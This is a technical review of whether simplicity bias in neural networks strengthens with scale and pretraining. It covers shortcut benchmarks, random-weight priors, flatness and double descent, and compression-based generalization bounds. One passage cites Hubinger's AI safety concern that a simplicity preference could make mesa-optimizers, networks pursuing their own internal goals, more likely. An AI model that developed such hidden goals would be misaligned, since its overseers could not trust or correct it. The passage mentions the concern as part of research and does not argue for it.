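# Does simplicity bias strengthen or weaken as neural networks grow and are pretrained?

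## Simple features, shortcuts and what simplicity bias means

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a neural network to learn a simple solution when many solutions fit its training data. Researchers use it to explain why networks with more adjustable numbers than training examples often predict well on new data, yet often fail when conditions change a little. Researchers disagree about whether the bias grows or shrinks as networks get larger and as developers train them first on big, general datasets. Some of the disagreement is about the word "simple", which can describe a cue in the input or the whole function that a network computes.

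The usual example of a shortcut comes from the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. A classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so the classifier can get the answer from the bird or, usually, from the background. The bird is the core feature, which determines the label and still predicts it when conditions change. The background is a shortcut, or spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but fails when birds appear in unusual places.

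Which of the two a network uses depends on how it learns. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A small experiment might use a few thousand, while a large language model has many billions. At each step of training, an algorithm, usually some form of stochastic gradient descent, takes a batch of examples, computes a loss (a number for how wrong the outputs are) and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization or ERM, minimizes the average loss over the training set and makes no correction for subgroups. Pretraining is a long first round of training on a large general dataset, for instance to predict hidden words in text. Fine-tuning then continues from the pretrained parameters on a smaller dataset for a particular task.

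Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50, a standard pretrained image network, on the 4,795 Waterbirds training images. The images fall into four groups by bird type and background, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 images. Ordinary training gave 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the group where the model does worst, was only 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

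A classifier that used only the background would score about 95% on average and 0% in the worst group. The network came close to that when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, scoring 93.8% and 6.7%. With longer training it also learned something about the birds, and by the end it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions. Worst-group accuracy therefore measures how much the network relies on the shortcut, and it depends on the length of training as well as on the network.

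### Shortcuts in language

Text has shortcuts of the same kind. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, a dataset of 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of English. A model must classify whether the first sentence, the premise, entails the second, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses often used "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" to write contradictions, so a model can use these words to predict the label without comparing the two sentences. Sagawa and colleagues split the data into six groups by label and the presence of negation. After ordinary training, BERT, a pretrained language model, reached 82.5% accuracy on average but 65.7% in the worst group.

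Another test, HANS, goes after word overlap. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MultiNLI answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. They wrote templates for three versions of this rule:

- The lexical overlap rule accepts any hypothesis built from the premise's words, so that "The doctor was paid by the actor" seems to imply "The doctor paid the actor".
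- The subsequence rule accepts any unbroken stretch of the premise: from "The judges heard the actors resigned" to "The judges heard the actors".
- The constituent rule accepts any complete grammatical phrase, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" yields "The artist slept".

HANS has 30,000 such pairs, and the rule gives the wrong answer on half of them. The four models tested mostly scored below 10% on that half, where chance is 50%. HANS is an out-of-distribution test, meaning its examples come from different conditions than the training data.

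BERT did somewhat better than the other three overall, and McCoy and colleagues could not rule out that its pretraining data was the reason. But it scored 0% on sentences that only swap subject and object, although earlier work had found that BERT handles grammatical tasks that require telling the two apart. McCoy and colleagues attributed the failures mostly to the MultiNLI training set, where 2,158 examples support the lexical overlap rule and 261 contradict it. Adding HANS-style examples to the training data fixed most of the failures. A network can therefore have the relevant information and still score low on HANS because it does not use it.

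### Networks that used only the simplest feature

Nobody can say exactly how much simpler the shortcut is than the core feature in real photographs and sentences. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses synthetic data in which this difference can be measured, and its result shaped the later debate. Each input in the main synthetic dataset has 50 features, each of which predicts the label perfectly on its own. One feature is linear, with positive examples on one side of zero and negative examples on the other, so a single cut separates them. The other 49 are "5-slabs", in which the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, so a classifier needs four cuts. Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by this count, the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that gets the best accuracy the feature allows.

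To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers randomized some of them, replacing their values in each example with values drawn independently of the label. This destroys a feature's predictive power but preserves its overall distribution. They then measured AUC, here the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1.0 when the network ranks every positive example above every negative one and about 0.5 when its ranking is no better than chance. AUC fell to 0.5 when they randomized the linear feature but stayed at 1.0 when they randomized all the slab features together, which also barely changed the network's raw outputs.

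The outcome was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and when the simple feature had 249 complex ones beside it. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples used the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so the slabs were not too hard to learn. Image networks trained on pictures of a handwritten digit stacked above a photograph of a car or truck also used only the simpler feature, the digit.

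Shah and colleagues also tested whether networks ignore complex features only when the simple feature is perfect. They added noise to the linear feature until it could give at most 95% accuracy, and left the complex features, now 7-slabs, at 100%. Fully connected networks still relied only on the linear feature, and scored 94% to 95% on test data whether their layers had 100 units or 300. They scored 98.4% to 99.9% on the training data, which is more than the linear feature allows, so they must have fitted many of the remaining examples in a way that did not carry over to new data. The same thing happened on Waterbirds, where models with perfect training accuracy still did poorly on their worst group.

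This is less certain beyond constructed data. ResNet50 reaches 60% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, well above what it would get if it relied only on the background.

### Three quantities under one name

*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, a 2025 paper, defines simplicity bias as favoring simpler hypotheses even when more complex and possibly more robust ones fit the data equally well. This definition covers at least two things that researchers measure separately, and they often treat memorization as the opposite.

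Waterbirds, HANS and the randomizing test measure reliance on easy features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, object that "feature" has no rigorous definition outside datasets built around particular features. They propose a geometric definition instead. A network has simplicity bias if its output depends only on a few directions in the input space, while a second network, trained on everything outside those directions, can still classify accurately. They found this pattern on Waterbirds too.

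How easy a feature is depends on the learner. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, ranked pairs of image classes by how hard different models found them to separate, and the rankings agreed only in part. Agreement was low between a classical method working on raw images and a simple classifier on top of a network pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures. A feature that is hard for a small network trained from scratch may be easy for a large pretrained one, so the large network could stop using a shortcut without any change in its bias toward easy features.

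A preference for functions with short descriptions concerns the whole input-output rule. Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a function or dataset in a chosen code. Kolmogorov complexity is the ideal version, the length of the shortest program that produces the object in a fixed programming language. No procedure can compute it in general, but the size of any compressed file gives an upper limit, and Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses the size of a stored model in this way. The choice of language also matters. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) points out that, on finite data, one could pick a language to suit any notion of simplicity.

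Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured the preference for simple functions before any training. They set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function of seven yes-or-no inputs it computed each time. Each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and they estimated its complexity *K* with Lempel-Ziv compression, the family of methods behind zip files. The probability of a function fell off roughly as 2^(−*aK* + *b*), where *b* is a constant and *a* is the complexity penalty, or how strongly a learner penalizes hypotheses that take longer to describe. The penalty has to be steep to matter, because the number of functions with complexity *K* grows as 2^*K*. When Mingard and colleagues weakened the penalty by starting from more widely spread parameter values, trained networks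 did much worse on simple targets.

Memorization concerns single examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines it by a comparison: take the probability that a network classifies an example correctly after training on the full dataset, and subtract the probability that it does so after training on the same dataset without that example. A value near 1 means that the network gets the example right only because it was in the training set. Averaged over datasets, the measure equals the gap between training and test accuracy, so the 40-point gap on the worst Waterbirds group points to a good deal of memorization there. (With language models the word often means reciting a text word for word, or extractable memorization, which is a narrower thing.)

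Memorizing training examples can help a network, although it sounds like a failure that simplicity bias should prevent. Feldman argues that real data have a long tail of rare kinds of example, and that a learner that has seen one instance of a rare kind cannot know whether it is a fluke or the only sign that more will appear. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) supports this with experiments in which some memorized images significantly improved accuracy on test images that looked like them.

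The three quantities don't always rise and fall together. The fully trained Waterbirds network relied on the background and fitted all the exceptions, so its shortcut reliance and memorization were both high. When Sagawa and colleagues put a heavy penalty on large parameter values, a common way to limit complexity, the network could no longer fit the exceptions, and worst-group test accuracy under ordinary training dropped from 60.0% to 21.3%. Memorization fell while reliance on the shortcut rose. The dispute about scale is over whether all three move in the same direction as networks grow and pretraining expands.

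People who say that scale strengthens simplicity bias mostly mean the preference for short descriptions. Huh, Cheung and colleagues write in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that "the bigger the model, the stronger the bias". Wilson adds that larger networks, once trained and compressed, take up less memory.

People who say that scale weakens simplicity bias mostly use the term to mean reliance on easy features. They mean that larger and pretrained networks rely less on shortcuts and learn more of the long tail. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) similarly predicts from description length that a learner gives up simple shortcuts for more complex features as training data increase, but this prediction is about the amount of data, not the number of parameters.

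## The argument that larger networks favor simpler functions

The argument that scale strengthens the bias toward simple functions begins with untrained networks. An architecture defines a parameter-function map, which assigns each setting of the parameters to the function the network computes with it. Many settings give the same function, and some functions come from vastly more settings than others. A search through the parameters will tend to end at a function that many settings produce, even if the search method does not itself favor such functions.

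### Why random weights give simple functions

The random-weights experiments on functions of seven yes-or-no inputs show how strong such a tendency has to be. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38. A network that has learned the right answer for 64 of the inputs can still label the other 64 in 2^64 ways, about 2 × 10^19, and most of these are wrong on about half of those inputs. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), the published version of that study, compares trained networks with a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit. The random learner does no better than chance on the remaining inputs, while the networks do much better, provided the target function is simple.

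Their explanation is that the probability of each function falls with complexity about as fast as the number of functions grows. A given function of complexity 20 is about a thousand times as likely as one of complexity 30, but there are about a thousand times as many functions of complexity 30. A random network is therefore about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity, whereas a function picked at random from the full list would almost always be close to the maximum complexity.

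Training data then rule out every function that gets a training example wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each remaining function *f*, given the training set *S*, is *P*(*f*)/*P*(*S*), where *P*(*f*) is its probability under random weights and *P*(*S*) is the total probability of all the remaining functions. Their relative odds don't change, so a simple function that fits the data is still far more probable than each complex one that does. Mingard and colleagues used this rule to predict the complexity of the functions that gradient descent finds, and the predictions matched the main trends.

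The cancellation has to be nearly exact. When the researchers weakened the complexity penalty in networks with tanh units, which have a smooth S-shaped response, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But complex functions are so much more numerous that the networks mostly produced them, and training could not make up for this.

These results are good evidence that networks have a bias toward simple functions, but much weaker evidence that the bias grows with size. The small networks in the study behaved much like the calculated behavior of infinitely wide ones, and Mingard and colleagues conclude that size "is not an important factor" in why networks generalize at all, although width may affect how well they generalize.

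An earlier theorem does connect the bias to depth, the number of layers. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) measure complexity by entropy. If *p* is the fraction of inputs that a function labels 1, its entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). A function that outputs 1 for 64 of 128 inputs has entropy 1, and a function that outputs 1 for only one of them has entropy of about 0.07.

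The argument starts with a perceptron, a single-layer network, without the constant term that shifts its threshold. With random weights, the number of ones among its outputs for the 128 possible inputs is provably equally likely to be anything from 0 to 127, with probability 1/128 each. Only one function has no ones, so that function has probability 1/128. The perceptron can compute seven functions with exactly one 1, and these share 1/128 between them. Far more functions have about 64 ones, so each gets a much smaller share.

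ReLUs are units that pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. In a ReLU network with infinitely wide layers, adding a layer never raises the average entropy and usually lowers it. This holds if the network has no threshold terms or if these terms vary enough. If they vary only a little, it holds once the network has enough layers.

The theorem proves that a bias toward one kind of simplicity, low entropy, grows with the number of layers. But low entropy is a narrow measure of simplicity, since a function whose outputs alternate 0101… has maximum entropy and a very short description. In the limit of many layers, the bias also becomes useless because the network almost always gives the same answer to every input. And because the theorem assumes infinitely wide layers, it doesn't address the effect of making a network wider.

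### The volume argument

Wilson's argument covers width and applies to trained networks. Wilson argues that the number of functions a network can compute matters less than which of them training is likely to reach. This responds to the usual worry that a network with more parameters should overfit more because it can compute more functions, including many that fit the training data but predict badly.

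For example, suppose a polynomial can include powers of *x* up to the fifteenth, but training penalizes large coefficients, with a penalty that rises steeply with the power. The polynomial fits a line to data that lie along a line, and uses higher powers as needed when the data are more complicated. In Wilson's tests, it did at least as well as both a second-order polynomial and an unpenalized fifteenth-order one at every dataset size.

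Standard neural networks have no penalty that singles out complex functions in this way, so something else has to do its job. Wilson proposes volume, meaning the amount of parameter space that a set of solutions takes up:

1. Adding parameters enlarges the set of functions that the network can compute, and many more parameter settings fit the training data perfectly.
2. Among settings that all fit perfectly, the training loss no longer favors one over another.
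3. Some of these solutions are sharp, so that a small change to the parameters ruins the fit. Others are flat, and many of their parameters can move a long way with almost no effect on the loss.
4. The volume of the flat regions can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, so flat solutions come to take up a larger share of the space.
5. Training is therefore more likely to end at a flat solution.
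6. A flat solution takes fewer bits to store, because nobody has to write down its parameters precisely.

High-dimensional geometry makes the fourth step plausible. If a flat region is twice as wide as a sharp one in every direction, it has about a thousand times the volume when there are ten parameters, and about 10^30 times when there are a hundred. Real regions have less regular shapes, so this example only shows how quickly a modest difference in width can multiply. Wilson treats the reason for the stronger bias in larger models as an open question and offers the volume account as "clues and intuitions".

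### Effective dimensionality and double descent

To test this account, researchers need a way to measure flatness. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, use effective dimensionality, an older quantity that estimates how many parameters the data have actually pinned down. It comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each eigenvalue λ of the Hessian gives the curvature of the loss in one direction through parameter space, large for a sharp direction and near zero for a flat one. The effective dimensionality is

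*N*_eff = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α),

where α is a positive constant that sets how much curvature counts as large. An eigenvalue far above α adds about 1 to the sum and an eigenvalue far below it adds about 0. Here is the sum for two invented networks, with α = 1:

| Network | Eigenvalues | Contributions | *N*_eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 parameters | 99, 19, 9, 4 | 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 | 3.64 |
| 6 parameters | 99, 19, 0.1, 0.05, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.95, 0.09, 0.05, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.10 |

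The second network has more parameters, but the data determine only about two of them. The other four can take almost any nearby value, so they add little to the length of the network's description.

Maddox and colleagues used this measure to explain double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network grows. They trained ResNet18, a smaller relative of the ResNet50 used on Waterbirds, at a range of widths on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. As the network widens, it first fits more of the structure in the data, and test error falls. Then it also starts to fit noise, and test error rises until the network is just large enough to fit every training example, a point called the interpolation threshold. Beyond this threshold, training error stays near zero while test error falls again. Effective dimensionality, which they calculated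 from the training data alone, fell along with test error.

According to the volume account, the few solutions that fit the data in a network at the threshold tend to be sharp, while wider networks have many solutions, most of them flat. Linear models behave similarly. With *n* data points, at most *n* eigenvalues of the Hessian can be positive, so each parameter beyond *n* adds a flat direction. If each new feature also carries a little information about the answer, the signal spreads over more parameters and the data constrain each one less.

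This is the best evidence for the volume argument, because it measures the simplicity of trained networks separately from their test error. But the result depends on whether a network grows in width or depth. When Maddox and colleagues varied the two independently in convolutional networks, wide but shallow networks overfitted, with low training loss, high test loss and high effective dimensionality. Greater depth lowered the effective dimensionality.

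### From double descent to a general claim about size

Huh and colleagues take the idea well beyond these experiments. They ask why a network with a billion parameters would not recognize dogs in some needlessly elaborate way that a network with a million parameters is too small to implement. They answer with the Simplicity Bias Hypothesis, which holds that deep networks tend to find simple fits to the data and that this tendency grows with size. Larger networks should then end up with a smaller range of solutions. The bias might come from explicit measures such as weight decay, which penalizes large parameter values, or from the networks themselves.

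Huh and colleagues offer this hypothesis as one of three explanations for why different networks come to represent data in similar ways. They rely on earlier work to support it, and their own experiments measure similarity between networks rather than simplicity. For example, they find that among 78 image models, the more capable ones have more similar internal representations. A growing simplicity bias could explain this result, but their other two explanations fit it equally well. Larger networks may get closer to a single best solution, and training on more tasks may leave fewer solutions that work.

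In *Inductive biases stick around* (2019, posted as evhub), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger made the inference from double descent explicit. Beyond the interpolation threshold, a small and a large network both have zero training error, so the large one's better predictions cannot come from a better fit to the training data. The difference must come from which of the fitting solutions training prefers. If training roughly prefers simple solutions, the large network has found a simpler one. Hubinger adds that the large network's raw parameters probably take more bits to describe, because they contain a lot of noise, and that his claim is about the "essential complexity" that remains once the noise is removed.

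Hubinger was arguing against the idea that a learner's built-in preferences stop mattering as models and datasets grow. These preferences matter for AI safety because they could affect whether training produces mesa-optimizers, networks that themselves search for ways to reach some goal. If mesa-optimizers are compact solutions, a stronger preference for simplicity makes them more likely.

Hubinger inferred from double descent that larger models are simpler. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied under the same post, starting from the ordinary view that larger models are more complex and concluding that "something crazy is happening with double descent". Their disagreement depends on how common the effect is. Shah accepted that it occurs in some situations but not that it occurs in most realistic ones. Another commenter pointed out that if developers stop training once performance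 on held-out data stops improving, as they usually do, the effect disappears and performance improves steadily with size.

Hubinger's version is also somewhat circular, since it infers that the larger network is simpler from the fact that it generalizes better. Effective dimensionality partly fixes this by measuring flatness instead, but a preference for flatness need not be a preference for short descriptions. John Maxwell made a similar point about smoothness in the comments. His examples were a tall square wave, which is far from smooth but easy to describe, and a random walk, which is smooth but takes a long description.

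### Does volume favor simple solutions as networks widen?

Researchers can test the volume argument without gradient descent. If good solutions take up most of the space of possible weights, then drawing weights at random until a network fits the training data, a procedure called guess and check, should work about as well as training it. Wilson cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which guess and check was competitive with ordinary training. Peleg and Hein later traced that result to flaws in the experimental setup. They found that greater width improved networks trained by gradient descent but did not improve guess and check.

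In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) analyzed guess and check mathematically in a simplified network that multiplies several matrices together. The network has to reconstruct a matrix from too few measurements, and the true matrix has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few basic ones. They proved that guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. They also proved that, for linear networks with suitably scaled weights, it gets better with depth until it is perfect. In their experiments, gradient descent did well at every width and depth.

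The result for width makes sense, because the entries of a very wide random product behave like independent random numbers. Matching the measured part then gives no information about the rest. In this setting, a wider network has more ways to fit the data, and those that generalize poorly take up more of the volume.

Real networks may behave differently, and the amount of data seems to matter. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, note that Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, while a study by Yang and colleagues that supported the volume account used far more. To test sizes between these, they used training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. They took image networks whose weights are all +1 or −1 and estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. Gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally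 shrank as the training set grew. The volume account therefore looks better with more data, but this isn't evidence that it looks better with more parameters. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the advantage of high-volume solutions disappeared once the network was wide enough.

### How far the bias depends on architecture

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) show in *Neural Redshift* how much the parameter-function map depends on a network's architecture. They gave networks random weights, computed the output at every point of a regular grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern in three ways: how much of it consists of rapid oscillations, what degree of polynomial it takes to describe it, and how well it compresses. The three measures agreed closely.

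ReLU networks produced simple functions at any depth and with weights of any size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose sharply as the networks got deeper or their weights got larger. Residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, kept complexity low at any depth. Layer normalization, which rescales the activity inside each layer, removed the effect of weight size. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias toward simple functions, and it was practically useless. An untrained GPT-2, an early language model, tended to generate fairly simple sequences, but how simple they were also depended on the type of unit.

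The initial preference for simple functions also affected how much networks relied on shortcuts. In one experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit beside a colored band, and in training both predicted the label. Networks with a stronger preference relied more on the color, while those with an intermediate preference were the most accurate on the digit.

Teney and colleagues found that width had no effect on the complexity of random networks, because the contributions of the units in a layer average out. By Bayes' rule, two networks that start with the same distribution over functions and see the same data also have the same distribution over solutions. If width doesn't change the starting distribution, volume cannot make wider networks simpler, and any added simplicity has to come from gradient descent. That would fit Peleg and Hein's result. The evidence isn't conclusive, since Teney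 and colleagues mostly used small networks and compared average complexity, which could stay the same while the probability of the very simplest functions changed.

### Rescaled weights and training error above zero

A known weakness of flatness as a measure of simplicity is that it can change when the function does not. For example, a network that computes *u* × *v* × *x*, with parameters *u* and *v*, gives exactly the same function at *u* = *v* = 1 as at *u* = 10, *v* = 0.1. If the network is trained on a single example where the input and the correct output are both 1, with half the squared error as the loss, the only nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian at these settings is *u*² + *v*², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. With α = 1, effective dimensionality rises from 0.67 to 0.99. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only models with the same parameterization.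 Wilson also accepts the problem, but maintains that the link between flatness and generalization is real because flat solutions are easier to compress.

A more serious difficulty is that large language models often have too much training data to reach almost zero training error. The volume argument and the inference from double descent both apply to networks that have already reached that level, so that only the choice among perfect fits remains. Wilson writes that language models "are in many cases not overparametrized", and Shah expected powerful AI systems to be "severely underparameterized".

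Below the interpolation threshold, the theory predicts the opposite trend. A larger network uses its added parameters to fit more of the data, and its effective dimensionality rises. Hubinger likewise allows that larger models can have more essential complexity than smaller ones before training error reaches zero. Double descent therefore cannot establish that a larger language model is simpler. Wilson also cites direct evidence from language models that does not depend on a perfect fit, including error bounds that tighten with size and a finding that larger models generate less complex sequences.

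## Compressibility and output complexity in trained language models

Wilson cites two kinds of direct evidence from language models. Some researchers have tested whether larger models give more probability to simple sequences of numbers. Others have compressed models to find out how many bits they take up. The first kind of test examines a model's outputs, while the second puts an upper limit on the complexity of the function the model computes.

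### Number sequences from short formulas

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, built integer sequences from the number 2 and the position *i*, using addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, the formula (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15, .... Each formula can be drawn as an expression tree, with operations at the branching points and 2 or *i* at the tips. The researchers listed all the small trees and defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for a tree that produces it. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this measure can be calculated, because the language of formulas is limited.

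They then measured the probability that GPT-3 models of several sizes assigned to each sequence, from the small Ada to Davinci, which has 175 billion parameters. The models read the numbers digit by digit. Every extra digit lowers the probability of the whole sequence, so they cut all sequences off at 30 digits to make the comparison fair.

The average probability the models gave a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose, whereas it would have stayed flat for a model with no simplicity bias. Goldblum and colleagues report that this pattern was strongest in the larger models. The larger Davinci gave simple sequences more probability than Ada did, and its confidence rose faster as it was given more digits.

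This looks like the complexity penalty from the random-weights experiments, but it applies to sequences, not to the functions that networks compute. A model needs some machinery to recognize that 0, 3, 8, 15 follows a rule, so a more complicated function can give more probability to simpler outputs. Ada may also have done worse on the simple sequences just because it is worse at arithmetic.

### Is it a bias or a learned skill?

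Goldblum and colleagues also had untrained GPT-2 models, with random parameters, generate binary sequences. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest pattern that produces it when repeated, so 0000… has complexity 1 and 0101… has complexity 2. In a million sequences of ten symbols, simple ones were exponentially more common than complex ones. The untrained models could also predict the next symbol better than chance when the sequence was simple.

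For sequences of 100 symbols, the researchers compared average complexity before and after training. Sequences drawn uniformly at random averaged 98.36.

| GPT-2 model | Random parameters | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

Before training, the networks slightly preferred simple sequences, whatever their size, and size made a difference only after training. Teney and colleagues likewise found that width does not change the complexity of random networks.

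So the larger models did not start out with a stronger bias, but the trend among the trained models still has two possible explanations. Text contains a lot of repetition and regular sequences, and larger models may simply have learned more about them. Alternatively, training may push larger networks harder toward simple functions, and such functions may tend to generate simple sequences. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because larger GPT-2 models also fit text better. A fair test would compare models with the same loss.

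Researchers can also train models on data in which simple and complex examples are equally common and see which they favor. *The Density of Thought* (2026) reports such an experiment, using sentences at seven levels of syntactic density and models of 2 million to 50 million parameters. At every size, the models gave complex sentences more probability than their share of the training data, the opposite of a simplicity bias. Among ten pretrained models, from GPT-2 Small (2019) to Mistral 7B (2023), the preference for dense text also grew from one generation to the next.

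This doesn't directly contradict Goldblum and colleagues, because models from different years differ in much more than size, and a sentence with complicated syntax can still be easy to predict. But it does mean the trend toward simpler outputs depends on how you define "simple".

The closest recent support comes from time series forecasting, not language. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* gave forecasting models the beginning of a series and compared the probabilities they assigned to a simple and a complex continuation. Larger models favored the simple one more strongly. These models had also been trained before the test, so the objection about learned skill applies to them too. Nobody seems to have repeated the expression-tree test on the language models of 2025 or 2026, and that result still rests on GPT-3.

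### Compressing models trained on the same data

Compression tests the model itself instead of its outputs. The usual method relies on a generalization bound, a guarantee that a model's error on new data will not exceed its training error by more than a certain amount. A standard version is

expected error ≤ training error + Δ √((*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*m*),

where *L* is the length of the compressed model in bits, *m* is the number of training examples, Δ is the range of possible losses and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. A short file gives a tight bound because there are few short files, so it is unlikely that one of them fits the training data by luck. If *L* falls to a quarter of its size, the second term falls by about half.

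An ordinary language model is far too large for this, so Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, trained models in a form that was easy to compress from the start. Each model begins with random parameters, which anyone can regenerate from the architecture and a seed. Training adjusts only a short list of numbers, which a fixed formula turns into changes to the full set of parameters. To store the model, the researchers only had to round and compress those numbers.

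They did this for GPT-2 models of five sizes, all trained on the same dataset of web pages, which has more than 9 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They conclude that larger models are more compressible and have better bounds. For the smallest model, with 124 million parameters, the bound guarantees an average loss of at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The bounds for the four larger models were slightly better, between 11.95 and 12.10.

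These gains are small and don't rise steadily with size. The best bound is for the model with 458 million parameters, not the one with 849 million. The smallest model has the best bound on another measure, whether the correct token is among the model's top 100 guesses. Lotfi and colleagues tuned their method on the smallest model and tried only a few settings on the others, so the larger models could probably get better bounds.

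A bigger problem is that the compressed models perform much worse. The compressed 124-million-parameter model had a loss of 10.53 bits per token on held-out text, compared with 4.35 for the same architecture with ordinary training, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. The experiment therefore shows that larger networks contain slightly better solutions among the very short ones, but it is weaker evidence about the solutions that ordinary training finds.

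### When the data grow with the model

Developers usually train larger models on more data. In compute-optimal training, they choose the model size and the amount of data together to get the lowest loss from a fixed compute budget, which takes about 20 tokens per parameter. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, studied this case with Pythia, a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. For each model, they used the version closest to 20 tokens per parameter.

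Their bound limits the gap between the training loss of the original model and the expected loss of a compressed copy:

gap ≤ *C* ln *V* + Σ√*C* + √(2*C*) + quantization error.

*V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The quantization error is the loss added by rounding each parameter so that it can be stored in a few bits. The third term accounts for the loss added by adjusting the predictions to cap the loss on any single token. *C* is roughly (*N*/*D*) × *b* × ln 2 for a model with *N* parameters, *D* training tokens and *b* bits per parameter.

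Finzi and colleagues give a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 3 bits per parameter. The gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the first term accounts for about 1.2 of this. The training loss is around 2 nats, while random guessing would give about 11.

As the models grew, the three parts of the bound behaved differently:

- **Parameters per token** stay constant by design in compute-optimal training. With the number of bits per parameter also fixed, *C* does not change, so the largest term in the bound does not shrink.
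- **Loss variance** fell, with Σ dropping roughly as 1/√*N* toward a floor. Better models make narrower predictions, and the floor presumably comes from text that nobody could predict.
- **Quantization error** fell too. Finzi and colleagues explain this with the Hessian, whose small eigenvalues mark the flat directions of the volume argument. Rounding does little harm in those directions, so if the eigenvalues shrink quickly enough, a larger model needs fewer bits per parameter. They found rapid decay in the 70-million-parameter model but do not know why it happens.

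If larger models need fewer bits per parameter, *C* should fall as well. To check this without relying on a particular rounding method, the researchers estimated how much information training had put into the weights. Before training, a network contains almost none, since its architecture and random seed describe it completely. For each training token, they subtracted the final model's loss from the model's loss when training first reached that token. The sum of these differences estimates how much the model learned.

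This sum grew roughly as *N*^0.5. A model with 100 times as many parameters, trained on 100 times as much data, would therefore contain about ten times as much information, or a tenth as much per parameter. Its capacity, the amount its parameters could hold, would be 100 times larger.

The trend is more informative than the absolute numbers. For a billion-parameter model, the fitted curve gives about 19 bits per parameter, although 4 bits are enough to store a parameter with little loss. The estimate drops below 4 bits only at around 20 billion parameters, which is more than the largest Pythia model has.

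### Total information and information per parameter

Wilson's claim that larger models take up less memory after training seems to conflict with the finding that total information grows with scale, partly because the evidence comes from different settings. Maddox and colleagues found fewer effective parameters in wider networks trained on a fixed set of images, and Lotfi and colleagues also held the data fixed. In compute-optimal training, a larger model sees more data, so it has more to learn.

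Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who were not involved in the work on bounds, trained 268 language models with low-precision arithmetic for *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*. When they rounded only the weights to 4 bits, the added loss was proportional to *D*^0.161 / *N*^0.359. By this formula, making a model ten times larger reduces the added loss by 56% if the data stay the same, but by only 37% if the data also grow tenfold.

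Training on more data makes a model harder to compress. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) rounded the weights of trained Pythia models and found that the added loss grew as *D*^0.53, where *D* is the number of training tokens, or 3.4 times for each tenfold increase in tokens. This matters because many developers train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run.

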